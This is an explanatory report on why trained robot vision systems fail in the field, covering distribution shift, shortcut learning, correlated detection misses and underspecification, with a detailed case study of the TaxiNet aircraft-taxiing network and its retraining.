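# Machine-vision failures in working robots: how training leads to unexpected behaviour in the field

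## How robot vision is trained, tested and used

Machine vision gives a robot cameras and software that interprets the images, so that it can act on its surroundings. Today that software is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that engineers set by training it on examples instead of writing rules by hand. These networks help guide cars, drones and robot arms. Many of these systems do well in testing but go wrong in the field. The cause is sometimes the training, sometimes the sensors, and sometimes a poor decision the robot made even though its vision was correct.

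A harmless failure occurred in the Scottish Highlands in October 2020, when Inverness Caledonian Thistle played Ayr United while Covid rules kept supporters out of the ground. The club streamed the match through an unmanned camera that was supposed to follow the ball. *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (STV News, 2020) reported that the camera intermittently followed the head of the linesman, John McCrossan, instead. *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, in the local Inverness Courier, added that the ball was light-coloured, that the autumn sun was shining off McCrossan's head, and that viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal. One viewer complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, but the league admitted only to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". Pixellot, the camera's maker, promised an improvement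 by the next game but gave no technical cause, so the claim that glare confused the camera comes from the newspaper and the match commentator.

The way engineers build and check vision systems helps explain how a machine can behave as if it had a rule about linesmen, even though presumably nobody at Pixellot wrote one.

### Two designs

In a modular robot, a perception system turns sensor data (mainly camera images in this report) into estimates of what is where. A separate planner, often hand-written, uses those estimates to decide what to do. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a delivery drone as an example. One module locates the drone and the obstacles around it, another predicts how other moving things will behave, a planner picks a route, and low-level controllers drive the propellers.

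*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes the weak point of this design with two equations. If W is the true set of objects around a car and E is the perception error, the planner receives only W + E, and the car's response is DP(W + E), where DP is the driving policy. E can be a missed object, a phantom object, a wrong label or a wrong position. Many such errors do no harm, as when a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but still brakes.

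The other design, called end-to-end, drops this division and uses a single policy, usually a neural network, to map what the robot senses directly to what it does next. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot arm that has to fold clothes, wash dishes and pick up rubbish, a range of jobs too wide for anyone to write rules for. The drawback is that the policy doesn't give engineers a list of the objects it has detected. When a modular drone hits a tree, they can check whether the perception system reported the tree. With an end-to-end policy, they have only the images that went in and the movements that came out. Many real systems fall between the two designs, with a learned planner that uses the output of a learned perception system.

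### Training and the held-out test

To train a perception system, people first label images, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian. The training program runs each image through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. In imitation learning, a policy learns in the same way from recorded actions, and the label for each image is what a human driver or operator did at that moment. Other policies learn by trial and error, often in simulation.

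A network could memorise its training images, so engineers set some of the data aside before training, usually at random, and score the finished network on this held-out test set. A good score is sound evidence that the network will perform well on new samples from exactly the same distribution as the training data, meaning that each kind of image, and each right answer, turns up equally often in both. It doesn't guarantee good performance on images from a different distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a kitchen robot has to work in homes other than the ones where its makers collected data.

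Researchers trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one that differed in some way. For most pairs of datasets, plotting one score against the other on suitably rescaled axes gave nearly a straight line. This held for a task close to robotics, estimating the pose of objects in rendered images with altered lighting and textures, where a straight line accounted for about 97% of the variation across 39 models. Models that did better on the first test set therefore usually did better on the second, although scores usually fell between the two, often by a good margin. For some shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, the relationship broke down. A held-out test score is thus a decent guide to which model to pick but a poor forecast of how often that model will fail in the field. Even as a guide it is limited, because one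 training procedure can produce many models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use, a problem engineers call underspecification.

### When the field differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use. Write x for the input, say an image, and y for the right answer. The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which one can factor in two ways:

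p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Which factor moves determines the name of the shift.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for each image, given by p(y | x), stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose makers trained its vision on daytime images and then flew it at night. Trees should still be classified as trees, but they look different in the night images. This can cause errors because the network learned from a finite sample and approximates the correct answers well only where that sample was dense.

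Under *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x | y) does not. For example, if a pedestrian detector is moved to a country where more people walk, pedestrians look much the same but appear more often, so any estimate of their frequency that it learned in training is now too low.

*Concept shift* is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose a drone uses a learned model of its own flight, in which x is the drone's state and motor command and y is the resulting motion. As the motors wear, the same command produces less thrust, and the model becomes dangerously inaccurate. Concept shift can also affect vision. Yellow lines separate opposing traffic in the United States but mark roadworks in Germany, so the same image can have a different meaning when a network trained in one country is used in the other.

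All three describe whole populations of data. An engineer watching a robot often needs more urgently to know whether to trust the network on the current image. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. Sinha and colleagues concede that the field has no more precise agreed definition. This vagueness matters because a network can also fail on an input that belongs to the training distribution but is so rare that the training set hardly contained it.

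Networks fail on unfamiliar inputs partly because they learn shortcuts from familiar ones. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no causal bearing on the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left of the frame, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Both rules fit the training data equally well. A held-out test set cannot expose this mistake if it is split at random from the same data, because it contains the same coincidence.

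Real photographs contain many such coincidences. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A household robot may likewise identify a pan partly by the kitchen behind it, and fail to recognise the same pan on a sofa. Collecting more data of the same sort does not fix this, because the new images contain the same coincidence. A reasonable guess is that the Inverness camera's network had come to rely on something like "small, round and bright", a description that fits the ball in most football footage.

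Manufacturers partly protect themselves by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, speed and light in which a system is meant to work. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually concrete ODD for a study of a car's object detector: daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small city, modelled on Karlsruhe. An ODD can exclude night and snow, but it does much less to guard against a strange object on a fine day or the sun at an unlucky angle.

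### What real-time operation adds

A test set consists of still images, and the test does not measure how long the network takes to process them. A robot's surroundings keep changing while the network computes. The delay between capturing an image and having a result is called latency. A car on a fast suburban road, moving at about 20 metres per second, travels 2 metres during a latency of 100 milliseconds.

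*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) measured how processing delay affects a detector's score. At every instant of a city driving video, it compared the detector's most recent output with where the objects were by then. Average precision, a standard score for object detection that runs from 0 to 100, dropped from 38.0 to 6.2. Tracking objects from frame to frame, forecasting their positions and scheduling the computation better raised it to 17.8, and simulating unlimited processors raised it only to 20.3. Hardware and software have since improved, and *StreamYOLO* (2022) describes detectors fast enough to finish before the next frame arrives, which narrows the gap considerably. Their output is still one frame old, and at 30 frames a second, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels about 70 centimetres in that time.

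Latency also varies, and it tends to rise when fast updates matter most. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, timed pedestrian-tracking software on a small computer of the kind that robots carry. Several of the programs fell below ten updates a second in crowded scenes.

Robots also operate in a closed loop because their actions change what they sense next, so one error affects later inputs. A drone may learn how other aircraft react to it from slow, cautious flights. If it then uses what it learned to fly aggressively, its own change in behaviour makes the other aircraft react differently, and its predictions no longer hold. The loop is particularly hazardous for policies trained to copy people, because a small steering error leads to a view that the human driver never recorded, and a larger error may follow.

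### Misses that come together

Suppose a detector misses a person in 2% of frames. One missed frame hardly matters, because the robot gets another look a fraction of a second later. But at ten frames a second, ten misses in a row would leave it blind to the person for a second. If misses were independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.02 to the tenth power, or about 10⁻¹⁷, which is roughly one case in 300 million years of footage.

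That number is not credible, because whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next. Low sun, an odd posture or a coat the same colour as the wall behind it will still be there a tenth of a second later. The detector might miss the person in every frame of one encounter in a hundred, because the conditions are so bad, and miss about 1% of frames in the other ninety-nine. The overall miss rate, and so the test score, would still be about 2%, but the probability of ten misses in a row would be about one in a hundred.

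Salay and colleagues ran a calculation of this type for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour. Their detector used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, at ten frames a second. A tracker, the software that links detections over time, covered short gaps and dropped a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. The car might then stop braking and even accelerate, and in the worst case a crash became unavoidable after five more frames, or about half a second. The danger threshold was therefore fourteen misses. In ordinary scenes the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames, which the researchers raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. Assuming that each miss was independent of the others, they put the chance of fourteen or more misses during one approach at no more than about 1 in 87,000. They note that this assumption fails for a car that looks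 unusual, because a detector that misses it once will probably go on missing it, so the estimate is of little use for such a car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a later paper on runtime monitoring, applies the same count of nine plus five misses to a camera-based detector.

Experiments that vary when detections are missed find the same thing. Piazzoni and colleagues made the vehicle ahead disappear at random from a simulated car's perception, for periods of different lengths. Detecting the vehicle in more than about 75% of frames did little more to prevent collisions, but the length of the gaps mattered a great deal. Frequent short losses can also be dangerous. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the software treated the person as a new object after each loss, so it could not work out a walking speed and did not brake.

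In *GateTrace*, a study from outside robotics, He, Yu and Wong (2026) tested software that counts people crossing a line in a fixed camera's view. When they deleted half of the observations at scattered points, the software still caught about 90% of crossings. When they deleted the same number in one unbroken run, it caught about 22%, partly because its counting rule restarts after a half-second gap.

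A tracker can follow a person through a gap in detections for only a limited time. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados gave seven trackers the same lidar detections, recorded by a mobile robot among pedestrians, and measured how often each tracker still had the right person in roughly the right place after one second without a detection of that person. The best tracker did in 45% of cases, and five of the seven did in fewer than 1%.

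### Where engineers can act

Before release, engineers can address these problems by widening the training data and deliberately testing in conditions that differ from it. They can also look for long runs of misses as well as counting them, and narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to what the tests support.

During operation, developers can add a runtime monitor, software that watches the working system and raises an alarm when its output should not be trusted. The alarm is useful only if the robot has a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as braking to a stop. Whether a fallback is safe depends on where the robot is. Sinha and colleagues' drone could land when its vision becomes unreliable, but landing on a busy road would be dangerous.

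After an incident, engineers can trace the cause, retrain the network, or restrict where the robot may work. Pixellot, for example, promised to fix its camera by the next match. Sinha and colleagues warn that retraining may leave a shortcut in place if engineers simply add the new recordings to the old ones. They also advise against saving data only when the robot fails, because a reliable robot fails too rarely to supply many examples, even though its individual components often make errors.

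## An aircraft-taxiing network that steered off the runway

Pixellot never published a technical cause for the Inverness camera's mistake. Failures are much better documented for TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. Boeing developed it for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a University of California team working with Boeing found conditions in which TaxiNet failed, traced the causes and retrained the network. The team worked in a flight simulator, where they could switch off a suspected cause and repeat the same test.

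### How TaxiNet steers

TaxiNet has the modular design described earlier. A forward-facing camera is mounted on the right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A short hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

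The controller has no other source of information, so a lasting error in the estimates becomes a lasting error in position. In the version that Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied, the steering command depends on this sum:

−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

Here p̂ is the estimated cross-track error in metres and θ̂ is the estimated heading error in degrees. The aircraft stops turning when the sum is zero. If every estimate places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right, the controller steers left until the estimate reads zero, and the aircraft settles 2 metres left of the line. A constant heading error of 3 degrees would push it about 1.8 metres off (0.44 × 3 ÷ 0.74). Either error makes the aircraft violate the requirement even though the controller is working as designed. Errors caused by something that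 stays in view are more dangerous than errors that change direction from one image to the next, because the changing errors partly cancel out before the aircraft has moved far.

### The search for failures

The testers used VerifAI, a toolkit that picks test conditions, runs a simulation under them and scores the result. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion while TaxiNet steered, so each test ran in a closed loop. Engineers call this approach falsification because it looks for cases that violate a safety requirement rather than trying to prove that the requirement always holds.

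Each test had six settings: the aircraft's sideways position (up to 8 metres from the centreline), its distance along the runway (up to 2,000 metres), its heading (up to 30 degrees off course), the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud and the amount of rain. All these conditions could plausibly occur at a real airport, whereas attacks that fool a network by changing individual pixels may produce images no camera would record. The testers also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but dropped it because it made almost no difference.

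Because many runs began well away from the centreline, the testers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and had to stay within that distance for the rest of a 30-second run. The testers chose starting positions from which this was always possible.

Boeing did not give the Berkeley testers its training details, including which images it had used, until they had drawn their conclusions, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. The testers then trained their own copy of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments to check that differences between the two teams' computers had not affected the results. The repeat experiments confirmed the findings and produced the published figures.

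In about 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. TaxiNet therefore failed in a large share of the conditions the testers considered reasonable. These percentages don't predict how often it would fail in service, because a real aircraft would seldom start taxiing 8 metres off the line and pointing 30 degrees off course.

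### Tracing the causes

VerifAI scored each run by how far the aircraft was from just meeting the requirement, with a positive score if it met the requirement and a negative score if it did not. The testers plotted these scores against each setting in turn.

Almost every late-morning run succeeded, while early-morning runs consistently failed. Fremont and colleagues attributed the early failures to dim light.

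The network performed similarly along most of the runway, but when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, the aircraft veered off completely, typically ending up some 30 metres outside the permitted band. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres. In the simulated images, the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings, which were the network's most obvious guides.

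The afternoon failures were harder to explain. TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. Too much light could not be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. Compared with a clear sky, dark stratus cloud made performance much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm.

When the testers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To find out whether the shadow was affecting performance, they removed the clouds, fixed the aircraft's starting position and varied only the time of day. They ran the tests once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance swung up and down through the afternoon with shadows on, but the swings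 disappeared when shadows were off. This test, which nobody could run on a real airfield, gives much better evidence than the original plots, in which the sun's angle and the brightness of the scene changed along with the shadow.

Some runs failed even at favourable times and places. The testers traced several of these failures to the aircraft starting at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.

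They still had to find out which part of TaxiNet was at fault. They repeated the failed runs with the network's estimates replaced by the aircraft's true position and heading, which the simulator knows exactly, and every run met the requirement. In Piazzoni and colleagues' notation from the previous section, this test sets the perception error E to zero and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The controller therefore worked in these runs when it had accurate information, though a different controller, perhaps one that compared each estimate with the previous few, might have coped with the network's errors.

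### What the training images lacked

Work involving NASA and Boeing connects these failures to the training data. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues studied a centreline-tracking system of the same design, with a network trained on images from 9 am. Its success rate stayed high from 9 am until about 1 pm, then dropped sharply once part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. They allowed deviations of up to 40 feet (about 12 metres), a far looser limit, so the later failures were large deviations. This is covariate shift, because the shadow changes the image but not the aircraft's position.

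Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, found a second gap when they tested a 24-layer version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five bands. The network chose the correct band for 84% of images from the central band but only 25% of those from the far left. They suggest this is because the training runs mostly followed the centreline.

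The network also put 38% of the far-left images in the central band, which is a problem because an aircraft that appears centred and pointing straight ahead gets no correction. It confused left and right in only 8 of the 11,108 images. A lack of off-course examples can thus affect a perception network that never chooses an action, as well as policies trained to copy people.

### Retraining and its side effects

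Fremont and colleagues first replaced the training images. They drew new conditions at random from the same wide range used in the search and saved one image from each, keeping the size of the training set and the training settings the same. The share of runs that met the requirement rose to 82%, and the share that left the runway fell to 3.9%. The more varied images had also fixed the shadow problem, and performance was now steady throughout the day under every type of cloud.

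Random sampling leaves clusters and gaps, so the testers trained another network on conditions chosen by a Halton sequence, a mathematical rule that spreads points more evenly. This network met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. Chance can move a success rate by about a percentage point in a test of 4,000 runs, so the two networks were roughly equal on the main requirement. The drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be chance. Filling the gaps seems to have prevented many of the worst failures without making ordinary tracking much more precise.

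The runway intersection still caused problems. For a third network, the testers took 50% of the training images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from 20%, and 35% from the first 400 metres, another weak spot, also up from 20%. With this network, the aircraft met the requirement in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. Near the intersection it now rarely left the runway, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline.

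This network did worse than the previous two on the rest of the runway. The training set had not grown, so every extra image of the intersection replaced one from elsewhere. The remaining 1,200 metres, well over half the distance tested, now supplied 15% of the images, down from 60%. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might be necessary to improve performance on the whole runway at once.

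They also kept the old images and added 20% more, then trained the network that had scored 82% for 20 more passes. One version added images from the same wide range as before. Another added images from an automatic search for failures, which had settled mainly on the area around the intersection without using a map. A third added only images of the intersection.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
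|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Same number, varied at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Same number, spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Same number, more from the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% more of the same kind | 85% | not given |
| Random set plus 20% from the failure search | 82% | not given |
| Random set plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | not given |

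The last result is surprising because the testers removed nothing from the training set and added correctly labelled examples of the scene the network handled worst. The same amount of extra training with ordinary images raised the score to 85%, so the harm must have come from the kind of image they added.

Fremont and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the way networks learn suggests some likely reasons. Training adjusts one shared set of values to reduce the average error over all the images. The added pictures increased one 200-metre stretch's share of the set from about a tenth to about a quarter, so an adjustment that helps there can reduce the average error even if it makes the estimates slightly worse elsewhere. The centreline and edge markings are also hidden at the intersection, so a network has to rely on other features of the scene to do well there, and those may be misleading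 on an ordinary stretch of runway.

Slightly worse estimates can have a large effect on the test result, because training measures the average error on single images, while the requirement is pass or fail over a whole run. If the aircraft normally settles 1.2 metres from the line, a further steady error of half a metre makes it fail.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had more success with adding failure images to the training data, but faced a similar trade-off. They took images from situations in which another version of TaxiNet left the runway, added them to its original training data and trained it further. The set of starting conditions that led the aircraft off the runway shrank by 20%. They had to repeat the failure images often enough to influence the network while keeping enough safe ones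 to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned. The retrained network still did worse than the old one from some starting positions. At Atlanta's airport, which had supplied none of the added images, its average estimation error fell by 10%, but the aircraft still went off course where another runway merged from the right.

Both studies suggest that engineers should repeat every test after retraining, including those the old network passed. If Fremont and colleagues had checked only the intersection, they could not have seen how their changes affected the rest of the runway.

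### How far the result goes

Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system" and note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. They completed only one round of searching, diagnosis and retraining. Further rounds, more images or a larger network might have improved the result.

A more basic limit is that the new networks were trained and tested on the same runway in X-Plane. Their improvement shows that they can handle the simulator's shadows and weather, but real concrete, worn paint and sunlight in the lens could still cause errors. The later section on racing drones discusses this problem.

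The search also finds only failures that involve the settings it varies. The six settings did not include a faulty or dirty camera, which He and colleagues at NASA tested. They found that wrong brightness or low contrast could send the aircraft into the grass. They also put a small black square on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it caused a drastic drop in performance, which a test with the square in only one position could easily have missed.

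### Later work on the same aircraft

Random testing is also slow to find rare failures. Chakraborty and Bansal instead used reachability analysis. They divided the possible sideways positions, distances along the runway and headings into a grid of about a million points, generated the camera image at each point and recorded the resulting steering command. They then worked backwards from the runway's edges to find every starting point from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. This took six and a half hours. Simulating a separate run from every point would have taken an estimated 67 days, largely because the simulator would have had to generate the same views repeatedly.

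They repeated the calculation with perfect estimates in place of the network's. The aircraft still left the runway from some starting points, because it began too close to the edge and heading towards it. The other starting points were dangerous because of errors in the vision system. More of these were to the right of the centreline, because the camera on the right wing captures less of the runway from that side.

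In one group of failures, the network's estimates followed a painted strip at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline, and the controller steered the aircraft off the edge. This happened only from some positions. The aircraft taxied successfully when the researchers covered the strip with a patch the colour of the runway, and also at night, when the strip was too dark to see. Brightening only the strip in a night-time image increased the estimation error. Night was not safer overall, because the centreline became too faint when the aircraft was near the left edge. Random testing needed an average of 145 runs to produce the strip failure once, so it would barely have shown up in plots of typical performance like those that exposed the shadow problem.

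The shadow hardly affected the network that Chakraborty and colleagues tested in 2024. That network first averages each image down to a much coarser one. They credit this step for the network's steady performance under cloud, and it may also weaken the effect of shadows. Two networks trained for the same job can evidently have quite different weaknesses, so the failures found in one are a poor guide to those of the other.

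Other researchers have tried to prove that a taxiing network is safe, which no number of simulated runs can do. A proof has to cover every image the camera might produce, and nobody has a formula that describes all those images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) therefore replaces the camera with a second neural network, which generates a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation in the images. The combined network takes only four numbers as input, few enough for a computer to check whole ranges of positions at once.

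The drawback is that the method greatly simplifies the images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that it shrinks colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which reduces 216,000 numbers to 128. A shadow or painted strip that misled the full-size network may vanish or look quite different in the smaller image.

This small version has become a standard test problem, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a task built on it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, report that researchers have since verified the taxiing problem, and they offer a better substitute for the camera. Even their smallest model matches unseen simulator images more closely than the earlier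 one, with about a fifth as many adjustable values. They trained it on simulated images too, and they say a proof applies to the substitute and carries over to a real camera only as far as the two agree. Falsification can thus find real weaknesses in detailed images, but ruling out others takes verification, which works only for a much simpler picture of the runway. A later section covers the monitors and fallbacks researchers have also built for this aircraft.

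Boeing has meanwhile tested automated taxiing on a real single-engine Cessna Caravan, the type of aircraft simulated in much of the TaxiNet research. It taxied along a runway at a NASA site in California with its pilots largely hands-off (Boeing, 2025). The announcement does not mention TaxiNet. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated machine-learning taxiing with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out what regulators should require of such systems. In the design Boeing outlined for that project, a learned perception system again passes information to a separate control system, but pilots oversee the whole system. Boeing has said only that it may later test the technology on a commercial jetliner.

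## Models with the same test score that behave differently in use

The versions of TaxiNet had different weaknesses partly because their designs differed, but networks with the same design, training images and settings can also have different weaknesses. Training is partly random because the network's adjustable values usually start as random numbers and the program shuffles the images before each pass. A number called the random seed determines these random choices. Engineers usually pick it arbitrarily, and training again with another seed gives a slightly different network.

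Because of the underspecification mentioned in the first section, different models can score equally well on the held-out test, and the team gets one of them more or less at random. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this arbitrary choice can determine how a network behaves in the field.

### What the training data leave open

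D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the value of the whole expression. If β is 1.3 and D is 1, the growth rate is 0.3 per day. If β is 0.4 and D is 10, it is also 0.3. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%. The version a fitting program returns depends on the guess it started from. A neural network has millions of adjustable values instead of two, which leaves far more room for this kind of ambiguity.

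In an underspecified problem, a network that relies on the right features can score just as well as one that relies on a shortcut. In the stars and moons example in the first section, shape and position both predicted the answer perfectly. In the usual account of distribution shift, by contrast, using the shortcut improves the test score, so every network should learn it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a network had to use them to get the best possible test score, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped.

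Engineers can distinguish the two problems by training the same network several times and testing every copy in new conditions. If all the copies fail in the same way, the training data are probably the cause. If some copies fail and others work, the difference comes from the random seed. Both problems can occur at once, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

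The main vision experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and then the standard benchmark for image classifiers. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a common network of the time, 50 times, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the starting values.

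They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. One set of tests used the ImageNet test photographs with artificial damage, such as heavy pixelation or blur. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and poses. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. Roughly two-thirds of the copies would normally fall within one standard deviation of the average.

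| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the copies lost accuracy, which is ordinary distribution shift, but the differences in accuracy between them are the sign of underspecification. For ResNet-50, the spread was more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on the standard test, so one copy might recognise 17% of the pixelated photographs and another 22%. BiT's extra training made it much more accurate on damaged images, but its copies still varied widely in accuracy when the contrast changed.

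The spread was much smaller for altered brightness and on ObjectNet. Models with similar overall scores can still make different mistakes. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the photographs on average, compared with about 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same types of object. Some of that increase is expected, because the copies made more mistakes on ObjectNet and two wrong answers can differ.

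A copy's standard test score was a weak predictor of its performance on the stress tests. For the damaged photographs, the researchers found no correlation distinguishable from zero. For ObjectNet, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

Another of their experiments is closer to giving a robot a new camera. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the final stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera not used in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on images from the new camera, and a difference in spread this large would arise by chance only about 7 times in 1,000.

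The researchers also compared two copies' estimates of the probability of disease with how often disease was present. The estimates were almost equally reliable on the four familiar types of camera but differed markedly in reliability on the new one. A similar difference could matter in a car that brakes when the estimated probability of a pedestrian passes a fixed threshold, because two copies with the same test score might brake at different moments.

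### Choosing a network by its test score

Development teams often train a network several times, save copies called checkpoints along the way, and release the one with the best test score. This gains them very little if the candidates differ only by random seed. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a gap of about half a percentage point on ImageNet between the best and worst seeds, which was large enough at the time to be published as an advance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) suggests that much of such a gap depends on which photographs happen to be in the test set. It estimated that the accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points over the whole distribution the test photographs came from. On test sets drawn from a different distribution, some of the differences between runs were large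 and were not explained by the choice of photographs.

A team that picks the model with the best test score therefore knows almost nothing about which field behaviour it will get. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the copy of the model with the best ImageNet score was about as likely as any other to be among the worst on pixelated images.

A team can use a stress test to choose between candidates that are tied on the standard test, and doing so need not reduce ordinary accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues recommend selecting models this way and warn that averaging the predictions of many copies may not work as well. On pixelated photographs, the average of all 50 ResNet-50 copies never beat the best single copy. That comparison probably overstates the single copy's advantage, since part of its lead may be luck on those particular images, and a team would need to test it on new ones to confirm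 the lead. Disagreement between copies can also serve as an alarm, which a later section covers.

Stress tests have to match the conditions a network will face in use, because its result on one test often doesn't predict its result on another. The copies that did best on pixelated photographs were not reliably better on blurred ones. For TaxiNet, a useful set of tests would include early-morning light, the aircraft's shadow and the runway intersection, and engineers would run it on every candidate network. Selection also works only if at least one candidate is good, and even the best ResNet-50 copy probably recognised only about a quarter of the pixelated photographs.

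### When the test score is a good guide

These results seem to conflict with the straight-line trend that Miller and colleagues found between scores in familiar and new conditions. The trend held when they varied the network's design, the length of training and the amount of data. For several pairs of datasets it accounted for more than 99% of the variation between models.

Both findings can be true because Miller and colleagues compared models with widely differing scores, from simple older methods to the best networks of the day, whereas the scores of D'Amour and colleagues' copies differed by a fraction of a point. Suppose that the accuracies of many models in a new setting have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that a straight-line fit to their test scores explains 99% of the variance. The remaining 1% corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points (15 × √0.01), so two models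 with identical test scores could easily differ by 2 or 3 points there. The test score can show that a new design is better than an old one and still be useless for choosing between two copies of the new design.

Miller and colleagues' tissue slides are a strong exception to the trend. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital, which stained and imaged them differently. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the random seed cannot fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which means training on deliberately altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably.

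The trend also weakened when the researchers added independent noise to every pixel of small photographs, with the line explaining only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together as they do in real images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the trend can reverse when the training data contain wrong labels and many features irrelevant to the task. Models with better test scores then do worse elsewhere.

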